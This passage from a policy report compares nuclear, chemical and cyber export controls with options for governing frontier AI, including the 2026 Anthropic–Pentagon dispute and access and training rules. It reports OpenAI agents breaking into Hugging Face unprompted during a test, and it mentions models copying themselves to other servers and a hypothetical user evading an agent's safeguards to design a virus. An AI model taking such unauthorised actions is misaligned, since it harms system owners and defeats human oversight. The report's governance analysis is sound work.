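The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, nearly all of them critical. That autumn HP withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan because of the controls. The department never adopted the proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. Katie Moussouris, who later criticised the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, advised the American delegation.

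In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to report a flaw to those who can fix it or to respond to an attack, and they narrowed the controls on software. The American rules, which took effect in 2022, went further and allowed many exports without a licence. These exceptions depend mainly on the buyer and on whether the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool without the system owner's permission.

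The original rule failed because it described a technique that both attackers and defenders use. The exemptions work better because they depend on who receives the exploit and why. An exploit that goes only to the company responsible for the flaw has a fairly clear purpose. AI companies could apply the same distinction, for example by letting a model send a working exploit to a program's maintainers without showing it to the user. The AI company would have to know who the maintainers were, but that is easier than judging a stranger's intentions from a prompt.

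Even a well-written rule depends on the governments that issue the licences. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence and withdrew it only in 2016. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists but is not a member, approved exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware, which several governments used against journalists. A government can approve a sale because it wants a good relationship with the buyer.

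Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, including AI, states should restrict behaviour instead of capabilities. A ban on attacking hospitals, for example, doesn't require anyone to inspect software. They acknowledge that governments can then respond only after the damage is done. Waiting until then may be tolerable when the harm is a stolen database, but much less so when it is an epidemic.

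### The industries compared

The ratings for chemicals, biology and intrusion software follow Vaynman and Volpe, who rate intrusion software as part of a wider category of cyber weapons. The AI rating follows their forecast, and the encryption rating applies their criteria to a case they did not cover.

| Industry | Distinguishability | Integration | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Low: the same plant can make plastics or poisons | Low in armed forces, high in civilian life: few units use the weapons, but most industries use chemicals | Tonnes of material, declared factories, and whether the quantity fits the purpose |
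| Biology | Low: the same tank can grow a vaccine strain or anthrax | Low in armed forces, high in civilian life: medicine and farming depend on it | Laboratories, but a vial is easy to hide and a tank is easy to clean |
| Encryption | Low: a bank and a spy use the same code | High in both: armies and online shops rely on it | Very little once someone publishes the code |
| Intrusion software | Low: the same exploit can prove a flaw or attack through it | High in both: armies and businesses run on the same kinds of software | Sometimes the recipient, which can reveal the purpose |
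| AI | Low: the same weights can repair software or attack it | High in both, and rising: one model can do office work, research and military planning | Data centres and customers' identities, but hardly anything about what a model is learning |

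## Nuclear energy and the argument that advanced AI is a weapon

The same machines can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. In January 1946, five months after destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States began looking for a way to allow the power stations and prevent the bombs. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran the federal power agency in the Tennessee Valley, chaired the group. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was its physicist.

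### A plan to own the dangerous steps

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded that peaceful and military atomic work were largely "interchangeable and interdependent". If a country ran its own plants and promised not to make bombs, its neighbours could rely only on that promise.

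The consultants first considered sending inspectors and decided that inspection alone would fail. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to know as much as the operators, question staff of every rank, and recognise new methods that the operators were trying to hide. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would want such a dreary job.

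They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority carry out the dangerous steps. It would own and run the uranium and thorium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical research with radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some power stations.

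This would make inspection much easier. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, and inspectors don't have to work out what its owners intend, as they would if countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty have no such simple test for most chemicals, because that treaty depends heavily on purpose.

The consultants hoped to make fuel for the licensed power stations safe by "denaturing" it. This meant mixing in another isotope, a form of the same element with a different weight, to make the fuel unusable in bombs but still usable for power. Newspapers exaggerated this idea, so in April twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, published a clarification, which appears in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They wrote that someone could remove the added isotope, but that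 building and using the plant to do so would probably take one to three years. Denaturing would therefore delay bomb-making, provided that nobody already had such a plant.

Unlearning is a similar attempt to spoil a model for one use while keeping it good for others. But it delays misuse for much less time, because further training on ordinary text can undo it, and that training requires no special factory.

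Even for nuclear fuel, the consultants were too hopeful about plutonium. In 1977 the US government disclosed that it had exploded a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. The consultants did warn that the line between safe and dangerous work would move and the Authority would have to keep redrawing it.

### Why the plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch kept most of it but added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban nuclear weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards.

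The order mattered because the United States was the only country with bombs. Acheson's committee had noted that the plan required the United States to stop making them only at some stage after the Authority began work. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign geologists and give up its own bomb programme while the American stockpile was still growing.

The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even with a fairer timetable. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted in December 1946, ten members supported Baruch's proposals and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from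 taking effect.

So nobody found out whether international ownership would have worked, but the United States tried something similar at home. A 1946 law gave the federal government ownership of all the country's fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that made it. In 1954, a second law let private companies build and run reactors under licence.

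### Atoms for Peace and India's test

In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to help other countries use nuclear energy peacefully, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to promote this work and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. Governments chose roughly the arrangement the consultants of 1946 had rejected, in which countries own dangerous plants and outsiders inspect them.

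India used civilian nuclear aid to make a nuclear explosive. In 1955 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States agreed to provide the heavy water it needed, according to the Nuclear Museum. India promised to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only", in the agreement quoted by Abraham and Ramana. It then used plutonium from the spent fuel in what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion on 18 May 1974.

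India could argue that it had kept its promise, since some engineers then hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. But a peaceful nuclear explosive works the same way as a bomb. According to Schneider's State Department cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, Washington told India in 1970 that it would not accept explosives as a peaceful use of CIRUS plutonium. The warning didn't change the agreement, which had only minimal safeguards, according to the National Security Archive. The test still surprised the United States, partly because its intelligence agencies had not been looking for one, as Burr explains in *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*.

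A stricter arrangement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been in effect since 1970, but India never joined it. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested weapons before 1967 could keep them but promised to negotiate disarmament. After India's test, the main nuclear exporters also agreed to limit what they sold.

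### How much of the work is the same

The overlap between civil and military uranium can be calculated. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium with about 5% uranium-235, and weapon designers prefer about 93%. Centrifuges raise the percentage by spinning uranium gas so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the outside.

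Physicists measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The physicist Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, works out how many units each product needs. To make 1 kilogram of product, a plant needs *F* kilograms of feed:

*F* = (*p* − *t*) / (*f* − *t*)

Here *p*, *f* and *t* are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, the feed and the waste. The standard formula for the work is:

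SWU = *V*(*p*) + (*F* − 1) · *V*(*t*) − *F* · *V*(*f*), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) · ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

If the waste retains 0.3% uranium-235, a kilogram of reactor fuel takes *F* = (0.05 − 0.003) / (0.007 − 0.003) = 11.75 kilograms of natural uranium and 7.29 units of work. A kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes 232 kilograms and 202 units.

The table shows how many of those 202 units a country that enriches uranium in stages has completed when it reaches each level. Holdren gives the results for 5% and 60%. The result for 20%, the level at which a bomb becomes theoretically possible, comes from the same formula.

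| Uranium-235 reached | Material needed at this level for 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium | Work done | Work left | Share done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 232 kg | 0 | 202 | 0% |
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 19.7 kg | 144 | 58 | 71% |
| 20% | 4.7 kg | 182 | 20 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.6 kg | 196 | 5 | 97% |

A country with reactor fuel enriched to 5% uranium-235 has done nearly three quarters of the work needed to reach the weapons-grade level of 93%, because most of the effort goes into removing uranium-238. To produce 1 kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, a plant has to discard 231 kilograms of other material, and it has already discarded 212 of those kilograms by the time it reaches 5%.

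A power station also needs far more enrichment work than a bomb does. One large reactor uses about 20,000 kilograms of fuel a year, which takes about 146,000 separative work units to produce. A country that can enrich enough uranium to fuel one reactor could instead use the same centrifuges to enrich enough for roughly 15 to 30 bombs a year, depending on the design.

### Why inspectors can still do their job

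By these figures, civil and military nuclear work are about as closely linked as two activities could be. Yet eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them. Alliances, sanctions and the cost of a weapons programme are part of the reason, and so are the physical properties of uranium, which help inspectors.

Every route to a bomb starts with uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* points out that control would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Inspectors can also weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. The IAEA's rough threshold for a possible bomb is highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. In September 2025 the agency reported that Iran had held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites that June.

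Enriching natural uranium to weapons grade also takes time. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, calculates that one group of 175 Iranian centrifuges does 912 units of work a year. At that rate, it would need more than five years to turn natural uranium into 25 kilograms of weapons-grade material. Starting from Iran's 60% stockpile, it could produce enough for a bomb every 25 days. For this reason, Iran's 2015 agreement with six other governments and the European Union limited the level of enrichment to 3.67% and also limited the size of the stockpile. Negotiators chose 3.67% from a continuous scale, with no physical threshold separating safe from dangerous at that level, and inspectors could measure whether Iran had exceeded it.

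Inspection fails when inspectors lose access, and even when it works, others must act on the inspectors' warnings. Goldston notes that the IAEA could no longer monitor Iran's manufacture of centrifuges after February 2021, so Iran could have hidden some. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* adds that stockpiles of highly enriched uranium make secret sites smaller and easier to hide, because less enrichment remains to be done. By May 2026, after the strikes and a new war, Holdren judged it impossible to say how quickly Iran could get the material for a bomb.

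Comparing uranium with AI suggests that a large overlap between civilian and military uses doesn't by itself prevent control. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says it did not deliberately train to hack, built 59% as many Firefox exploits as Mythos 5. That figure isn't comparable with Holdren's 71%, but nothing suggests that ordinary coding and hacking overlap more than reactor fuel and bomb fuel do. However, AI regulators have no physical material to weigh. Hacking tests are the closest equivalent to measuring enrichment, but they show only what the testers managed to get a model to do. A company that gives away a model's weights also keeps its own copy, whereas Iran would have less uranium after shipping 100 kilograms abroad.

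### How the Department of War came to label Anthropic a risk

In early 2026, people began using the nuclear comparison to argue about who should control AI companies. They had previously used it only to discuss treaties. American officials were then using Anthropic's Claude models for classified work. Anthropic's contracts with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, did not cover mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose.

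According to Dario Amodei's statement, quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the department threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove its restrictions. It also threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", which the government had never done to an American company. Amodei refused to remove the restrictions and replied that the threats contradicted each other, because the label implied that Claude was a danger, while invoking the Act implied that it was essential to national security.

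On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the label. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run its models. The law seems to give Hegseth power only over work on government contracts. That evening, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to supply models for classified use. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* reports that about a week later, Anthropic and the military were talking again.

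### Ben Thompson: no state will tolerate a rival power

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thought that the government's treatment of Anthropic was extreme but that some such clash was inevitable. His argument has five steps:

1. Laws matter only if somebody has the power to enforce them.
2. A few capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, limit what even the United States can do. It could bomb Iran, but it can't safely bomb North Korea.
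3. AI may become a capability of this kind. Amodei expects it to be extremely powerful, and in January he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
4. A company that controls such a capability, and insists on deciding how the military may use it, is building a power that could rival the state.
5. No state will tolerate that.

Thompson concludes that the government will destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company accepts a subordinate position and leaves the decisions to Congress and the President. He also believes that elected officials should decide, but his main argument is a prediction about what people with guns will do, so saying that the government behaved badly does not refute it.

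The first two steps are mostly right. The third depends on the future, and Thompson agrees that today's models don't rival the American military. The fourth is the weakest as a description of what Anthropic did, because the company declined to sell its product for two purposes and the Pentagon found another supplier the same day. A supplier can veto a military operation only if the military has no other supplier or depends on one product too heavily to switch in time.

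Events since March are a harder test for Thompson's claim that there are only two options. In June the government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. The government had used an ordinary legal power, which worked and left the company and Amodei in place. Thompson could count this as subordination, because Anthropic obeyed. But if subordination only means obeying the law, Anthropic could accept it and still refuse to sell its models for some uses. Thompson would also leave these decisions to Congress and the President, but the demand and the label came from the executive branch.

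Open-weight models are another difficulty. Thompson favours them, arguing that AI will spread anyway and that the best defence against it is more AI. But if AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, a government that had subdued Anthropic would still face anyone who had downloaded an equally capable model. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro already matches Mythos 5 on some simulated attacks. Taking control of one company makes sense if it is the only source of the danger, which Thompson doesn't expect.

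### Noah Smith: why don't governments regulate AI as a weapon?

Noah Smith, an economics blogger and a friend of Amodei's, accepts Thompson's conclusion and explains it in terms of the state's monopoly on force. Americans may own guns, but they may not own a tank with a working main gun, let alone a nuclear bomb, because a government can't make laws or protect people if private armies can defeat it. Many people in the AI industry expect their systems to become more powerful than nuclear weapons. Smith thinks they can't also expect the government to leave those systems in private hands.

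Smith then asks why anyone is allowed to buy an AI agent if it is more dangerous than a tank. A chatbot could only explain how to do something terrible, but an agent can carry out some of the steps. He imagines an angry teenager who gets past an agent's safeguards, has it design a deadly virus, and tells it to find a laboratory that will make the virus and post him a sample.

He considers two answers. The first is that some dangerous machines are too useful to ban. A driver can kill people by steering into a crowd, but restricting cars as tightly as guns would devastate the economy. The second, which he thinks is the real reason, is that nobody has yet used an agent for a terrible attack. Similarly, few people thought of airliners as weapons before September 2001.

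Cars are a weaker precedent than they seem because one driver can do only limited harm. The 2016 lorry attack in Nice, one of the worst of its kind, killed 86 people, while Smith's imagined virus could kill millions. A government could reasonably accept many small disasters in return for a useful technology but refuse to accept an enormous one. So the comparison with cars is reasonable for an agent that helps people commit fraud, but not for one that can start an epidemic.

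Airliners are a better comparison for this report's question. After the 2001 attacks, governments kept airliners in civilian use but screened passengers more carefully and required stronger cockpit doors, which made hijacking much harder and left aircraft as useful as before. This was separation in access, and it worked because a hijacker has to pass through an airport. Running an open-weight model at home involves no similar checkpoint, but Smith's teenager would also need a laboratory. Requiring laboratories and DNA suppliers to check their orders could stop him whichever model he used.

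Smith's two arguments also support different remedies. If the worry is that Anthropic could overpower the state, the government needs control over Anthropic. To address the worry about the teenager, it needs to limit what customers can do. Taking over the company wouldn't do that, because a government-owned Anthropic could still sell the teenager the same agent.

Calling AI a weapon also suggests that somebody is using it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without being told to. Even a state with a perfect monopoly on AI, with every agent under its own command, could suffer an attack that no official ordered.

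### Dwarkesh Patel: AI is more like industrialisation

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel accepts that the Pentagon could refuse to buy from Anthropic. He writes that he would probably have done the same in Hegseth's place, because no army should depend on a contractor that can switch off its equipment. But he objects to the government trying to ruin a company for declining to sell.

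Patel gives two reasons for rejecting the nuclear comparison. The first is that AI has thousands of uses throughout the economy, like the machines of the Industrial Revolution, whereas a bomb has only one. If a technology's military importance entitled the state to control it, governments could have seized any factory. The second is that several companies make leading models, so the government has no need to take over one of them.

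He admits that industrialisation also produced bombers, poison gas and nuclear weapons. He says societies dealt with these by restricting those weapons and leaving the rest of industry alone. He would do the same with AI by banning destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, that would be unacceptable if a person did them.

But two of Patel's three examples support him less well than he thinks. Governments banned the use of poison gas, but they also sent inspectors into ordinary chemical plants. With nuclear weapons they went further, counting uranium in civilian power programmes and restricting sales of enrichment equipment. They left most of industry alone, as Patel says, but they monitored the part that could lead to a weapon long before anyone had built one.

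Having several suppliers greatly weakens the case for seizing Anthropic, but each additional supplier is also another place where a person can get the dangerous capability. Patel himself expects others to match today's best models within about a year. He would change his mind about private control if one company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers that nobody else could match. On current evidence, that is less likely than so many people having the capability that nobody can withhold it.

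Patel worries most about what governments themselves might do. He estimates that the United States has 100 million security cameras. If an AI model processed one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens per frame and 10 cents per million tokens, it would process about 315 trillion frames a year at a cost of roughly $30 billion. Patel expects the price to fall tenfold each year, which would bring the annual cost to $300 million within two years. A government could then monitor every camera in the country for less than the cost of many ordinary programmes.

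Patel therefore distrusts broad AI laws. Officials had already threatened Anthropic with one statute aimed at Huawei's equipment and another written to keep factories running during the Korean War. He fears that officials would stretch terms such as "catastrophic risk" even further. This is a good reason to write narrow laws subject to court review, but a less persuasive reason to have no AI laws, since the government threatened Anthropic without any.

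### A bomb or a factory

The argument that a weapon has one purpose while a model has thousands is a fair objection to comparing a model with a bomb, but a weaker one to comparing it with an enrichment plant, which serves hospitals, power stations and armies. The consultants of 1946 were trying to control the plants as well as the bombs while keeping the peaceful uses.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar comparison when the journalist Derek Thompson asked him why private firms should build something so dangerous for profit. In Thompson's *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (2026), Clark describes AI as a factory that makes cars, scooters and nuclear weapons at once. He says that some of these products belong only to governments, and that a company should work with governments to remove them from what it sells. Anthropic did this with the National Nuclear Security Administration,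 which looks after America's nuclear weapons, by testing how much its models understood about nuclear technology.

Clark's example of warhead design is the easiest case because hardly any customer needs that knowledge, so Anthropic can remove or block it and lose almost no sales. Hacking is much harder to separate from the commercial product because programmers use much of the same skill every day. Clark's answer to the nuclear comparison depends on the danger being separable, but hacking, the capability that worried Anthropic most in 2026, could be separated only partly and for a short time.

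### Which nuclear lessons carry over

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about governing AI. She accepts the usual objections to the analogy, including that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes faster than institutions can. But she argues that the comparison can be useful even when a policy can't be copied, because knowing why a policy worked for uranium helps explain why it may fail for AI.

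The lesson of the Baruch Plan's failure applies well to AI. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the weapons from spreading. China is likewise unlikely to accept AI rules that would freeze an American lead, and the two governments don't yet agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

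Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, and the philosopher Toby Ord infers from this that rival AI teams would stay close behind even a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. A developer therefore can't count on having a long lead at the end to work on safety. Open-weight models also support this conclusion, since their makers have stayed within about half a year of the leaders in hacking ability, and much of what they needed was already public.

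An inspectorate like the IAEA is harder to adapt to AI, because a model can change quickly and leaves no radioactive trace. Several of the works therefore suggest controlling advanced chips, which, like uranium, are physical and come from few suppliers. Baker argues that checking chips could make the problem about as manageable as nuclear inspection has been. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious, because chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling them may no longer help once someone releases the weights of a model trained on them.

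Hatz sees the most reason for optimism in ordinary domestic safety regulation. A company that wants to run a nuclear power station has to show the regulator in advance that it will keep certain risks below set limits. Governments could require the same of AI developers without deciding whether AI is a weapon, and the rule would cover accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in as well as deliberate attacks. But AI risks are harder to measure. Reactor engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve will fail, but Anthropic's biology tests gave ambiguous results, and a regulator who demanded proof of safety would have had to decide what to do with them.

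## Policies that suit a separable danger

Regulators who can't get proof that a whole model is safe could still adopt narrower policies. They could punish harmful uses, control what goes into training, restrict who gets the model, or pay for safer kinds of AI. Each policy works only if someone can separate the danger from the product in a particular way.

### Rules on harmful uses

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that governments should regulate the use of AI but not its development. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. In his view, the only way to stop all misuse is to offer the public a restricted service instead of the full model. He warned that a few companies and officials would then hold something far more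 powerful than anyone else had, and that everyone who wanted power would try to steal it, copy it or get a job controlling it.

Howard would instead regulate risky applications, such as medicine, and make people liable for the harm they do. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first. Governments would also secure dangerous equipment, such as DNA printers.

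The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud. They would therefore put most defences where attacks arrive, such as in email filters.

This policy is a loose form of separation in access, since anyone may have the capability and the law forbids only its harmful uses. Dwarkesh Patel's proposal to ban destructive uses works the same way. Section 4 of the US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is a current example. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws against hacking,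 identity fraud and wire fraud.

Punishment deters only people who expect to be caught. Suppose a ransomware gang expects to make $50,000 from an attack and has a 1% chance of conviction (both invented numbers). To deter it, the punishment would have to be as bad as losing $5 million, and a gang in a country that won't extradite it may face no punishment at all. If evidence showed that ordinary users could cause an epidemic with a model's help, relying on punishment would be the wrong policy, since no sentence could make up for an epidemic.

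A law on uses also deals badly with models that act unasked. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This challenges Howard's claim that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", which rests on the argument that a model does nothing until someone uses it. Howard could reasonably answer that a test is also a use, but a law on uses would then have to regulate how companies test their models, which is part of developing them.

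### Duties to filter data or withhold training

A law could require developers to remove hazardous biology from their training data, or forbid training exercises that reward a model for building a working exploit. Both rules assume that dangerous capabilities can be separated from commercially useful ones during training. The evidence for filtering is fairly encouraging for biology, though it comes mostly from small models. GRAM might let a developer keep the hazardous knowledge available to vetted customers.

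The nearest legal example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, because they can't easily monitor misuse afterwards. The code mentions filtering training data as one possible safeguard but leaves the choice to the developer. Anthropic's decision not to train Opus 5 on hacking was also voluntary.

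Lawmakers would have to decide whether to regulate the training or the capabilities it produces. An inspector with access to a company's records could check whether it had trained a model on exploit exercises, but a model can learn to build exploits without them. A limit on scores in hacking tests would cover skills that arise as a by-product, but it would also penalize a developer whose model got better at hacking only because it got better at programming.

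*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A rule about training fits this proposal because what a company leaves out of training is part of its conduct, and testing the finished model won't reliably reveal it.

The duty to withhold hacking exercises from training would be pointless if models trained without them became as good at hacking as models trained with them. Opus 5.5 may already have become that good without them, but Anthropic hasn't said whether it withheld them. Governments could start with a lighter duty, requiring developers to record what they left out of training and show the record to a regulator. That would settle whether Opus 5.5 was trained on the exercises and show whether the stricter duty was worth having.

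### Standards for access and for releasing weights

Each company now decides whom to vet and whether to publish its weights. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels give an example of how badly this can work. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published the weights of its updated R1 model with few restrictions, though the model scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks.

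Under Özcan and colleagues' proposal, reissued in February 2026, how openly a model is released would depend on how safe it is shown to be. Government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would set risk thresholds and design the tests. Most models would pass, and anyone could download them. If a model exceeded a threshold but was clearly useful to science, only researchers whose credentials had been checked could download it, an arrangement similar to UK Biobank's for genetic data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them access to the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

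They don't want to rely on licence terms. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

The weakest part of the proposal is letting vetted researchers download dangerous weights. Suppose each of 500 researchers independently has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking their copy. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, and a single leak could make the model permanently available to everyone. The sandbox is much safer because the researchers never hold a copy.

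Protecting the weights isn't enough, however. Just Security, a website on national security law, notes that a foreign user might get code for a missile guidance system by asking a public model. A legal standard would therefore have to cover what each user may request as well as who may hold the weights. It could specify how companies check identities, what records they keep, and how a rejected applicant can appeal.

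Such standards rely on separation in access. They do little if an equally capable model is available from a country that doesn't follow them, and Kimi K3.1 Pro already weakens them in this way. Howard's worry about power also applies, because somebody has to decide who counts as a trusted user.

### What the US order asks of developers

The executive order of 2 June doesn't require developers to do anything. Section 3 directs federal agencies to set up a voluntary process:

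1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

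In May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a draft that called for access at least 90 days before public release. The final order states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

The order relies mainly on separation in access, giving the government the model first, then trusted partners, then everyone else. To make this head start useful, Section 2 sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Nothing in the order calls for developers to train models differently.

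The NSA's tests measure only hacking, so a model that was very good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not be covered. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* supports the 30-day review but recommends that it also examine biological and nuclear weapons, and behaviour such as a model copying itself to other servers.

The government finished the detailed framework in August but kept it secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an August report based on accounts from people briefed at the White House, says the framework covers only closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Companies would have to limit which employees could use a model during the review and keep detailed logs of access. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

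Leaving out open-weight models is a serious gap. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering including these models. But a voluntary American process would still have little influence on Chinese developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that companies join to stay on good terms with the US government, and quotes a source who said, "China doesn't care about that."

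The process also may not be truly voluntary for American companies. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and it launched the model broadly only after the administration approved the launch in July. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but its argument is persuasive, because a company that has just watched the government shut off a rival's product will find it hard to refuse a request.

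The think tank wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. That would let the government still act quickly while making it harder to punish a company for political reasons. The administration has instead added another voluntary agreement, an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Trump and six AI companies signed in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

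### Favouring beneficial kinds of AI

Governments could also try to get helpful kinds of AI built before dangerous ones. Forethought, a research organisation, applies this idea to plans for an international AI project in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note it describes as work in progress.

Such plans usually let only the project develop frontier AI, often defined as any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Forethought objects that this would stop everyone else from building the most helpful AI along with the most dangerous. For example, a company couldn't train a very large model for forecasting, even if the model were useless for making weapons.

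Under Forethought's alternative, the project would have a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed the computing threshold and are meant to produce AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or that can create potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

Forethought considers AI research the most worrying capability. It expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can do all of that research. People would then have little time to learn how to control the new systems, and a country or company with a small lead could gain a decisive advantage.

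There are two ways to apply the restriction. Companies could be required to get permission for any run above the threshold. They would get it if they were trusted, accepted oversight and agreed not to try to improve the automation of AI research. Alternatively, companies could need no permit, but building a forbidden system above the threshold would be illegal. Forethought notes that permits are more restrictive and that the ban is riskier.

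Governments would encourage helpful AI with grants and prizes, or by promising to buy a system that met a certain standard. They could also have the project build such AI. Forethought's examples include AI that forecasts events, analyses policies, reasons about ethics, teaches decision-makers, or finds agreements that benefit both sides. It calls these abilities "artificial wisdom" and hopes for systems that are superhuman only in such fields, as existing systems are in chess and Go. Countries outside the project could use these systems too, so they would have less reason to race. The United States might even gain if a rival had an AI good at finding treaties both would accept.

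A reader of the note replied that it would be hard to define precisely which AI counts as able to do AI research. Forethought answers that the law doesn't need a precise definition, since fraud is illegal even though no statute can describe every kind of fraud. It also thinks the rule could be enforced. Only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs, so the project could test their models repeatedly during training and place supervisors inside the companies. A company that cheated would risk exposure by whistleblowers, a ban on further training and prison for those responsible, and it would have less reason to take those risks because it could make plenty of money honestly.

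The project could police large training runs fairly well, at least while they stay expensive. But suppose the computing needed to reach the same ability falls to a third each year (an invented rate). After two years, a forbidden model would take a ninth of the original computing, and many more companies could train one below the threshold. The project would have to keep lowering the threshold and supervising more companies.

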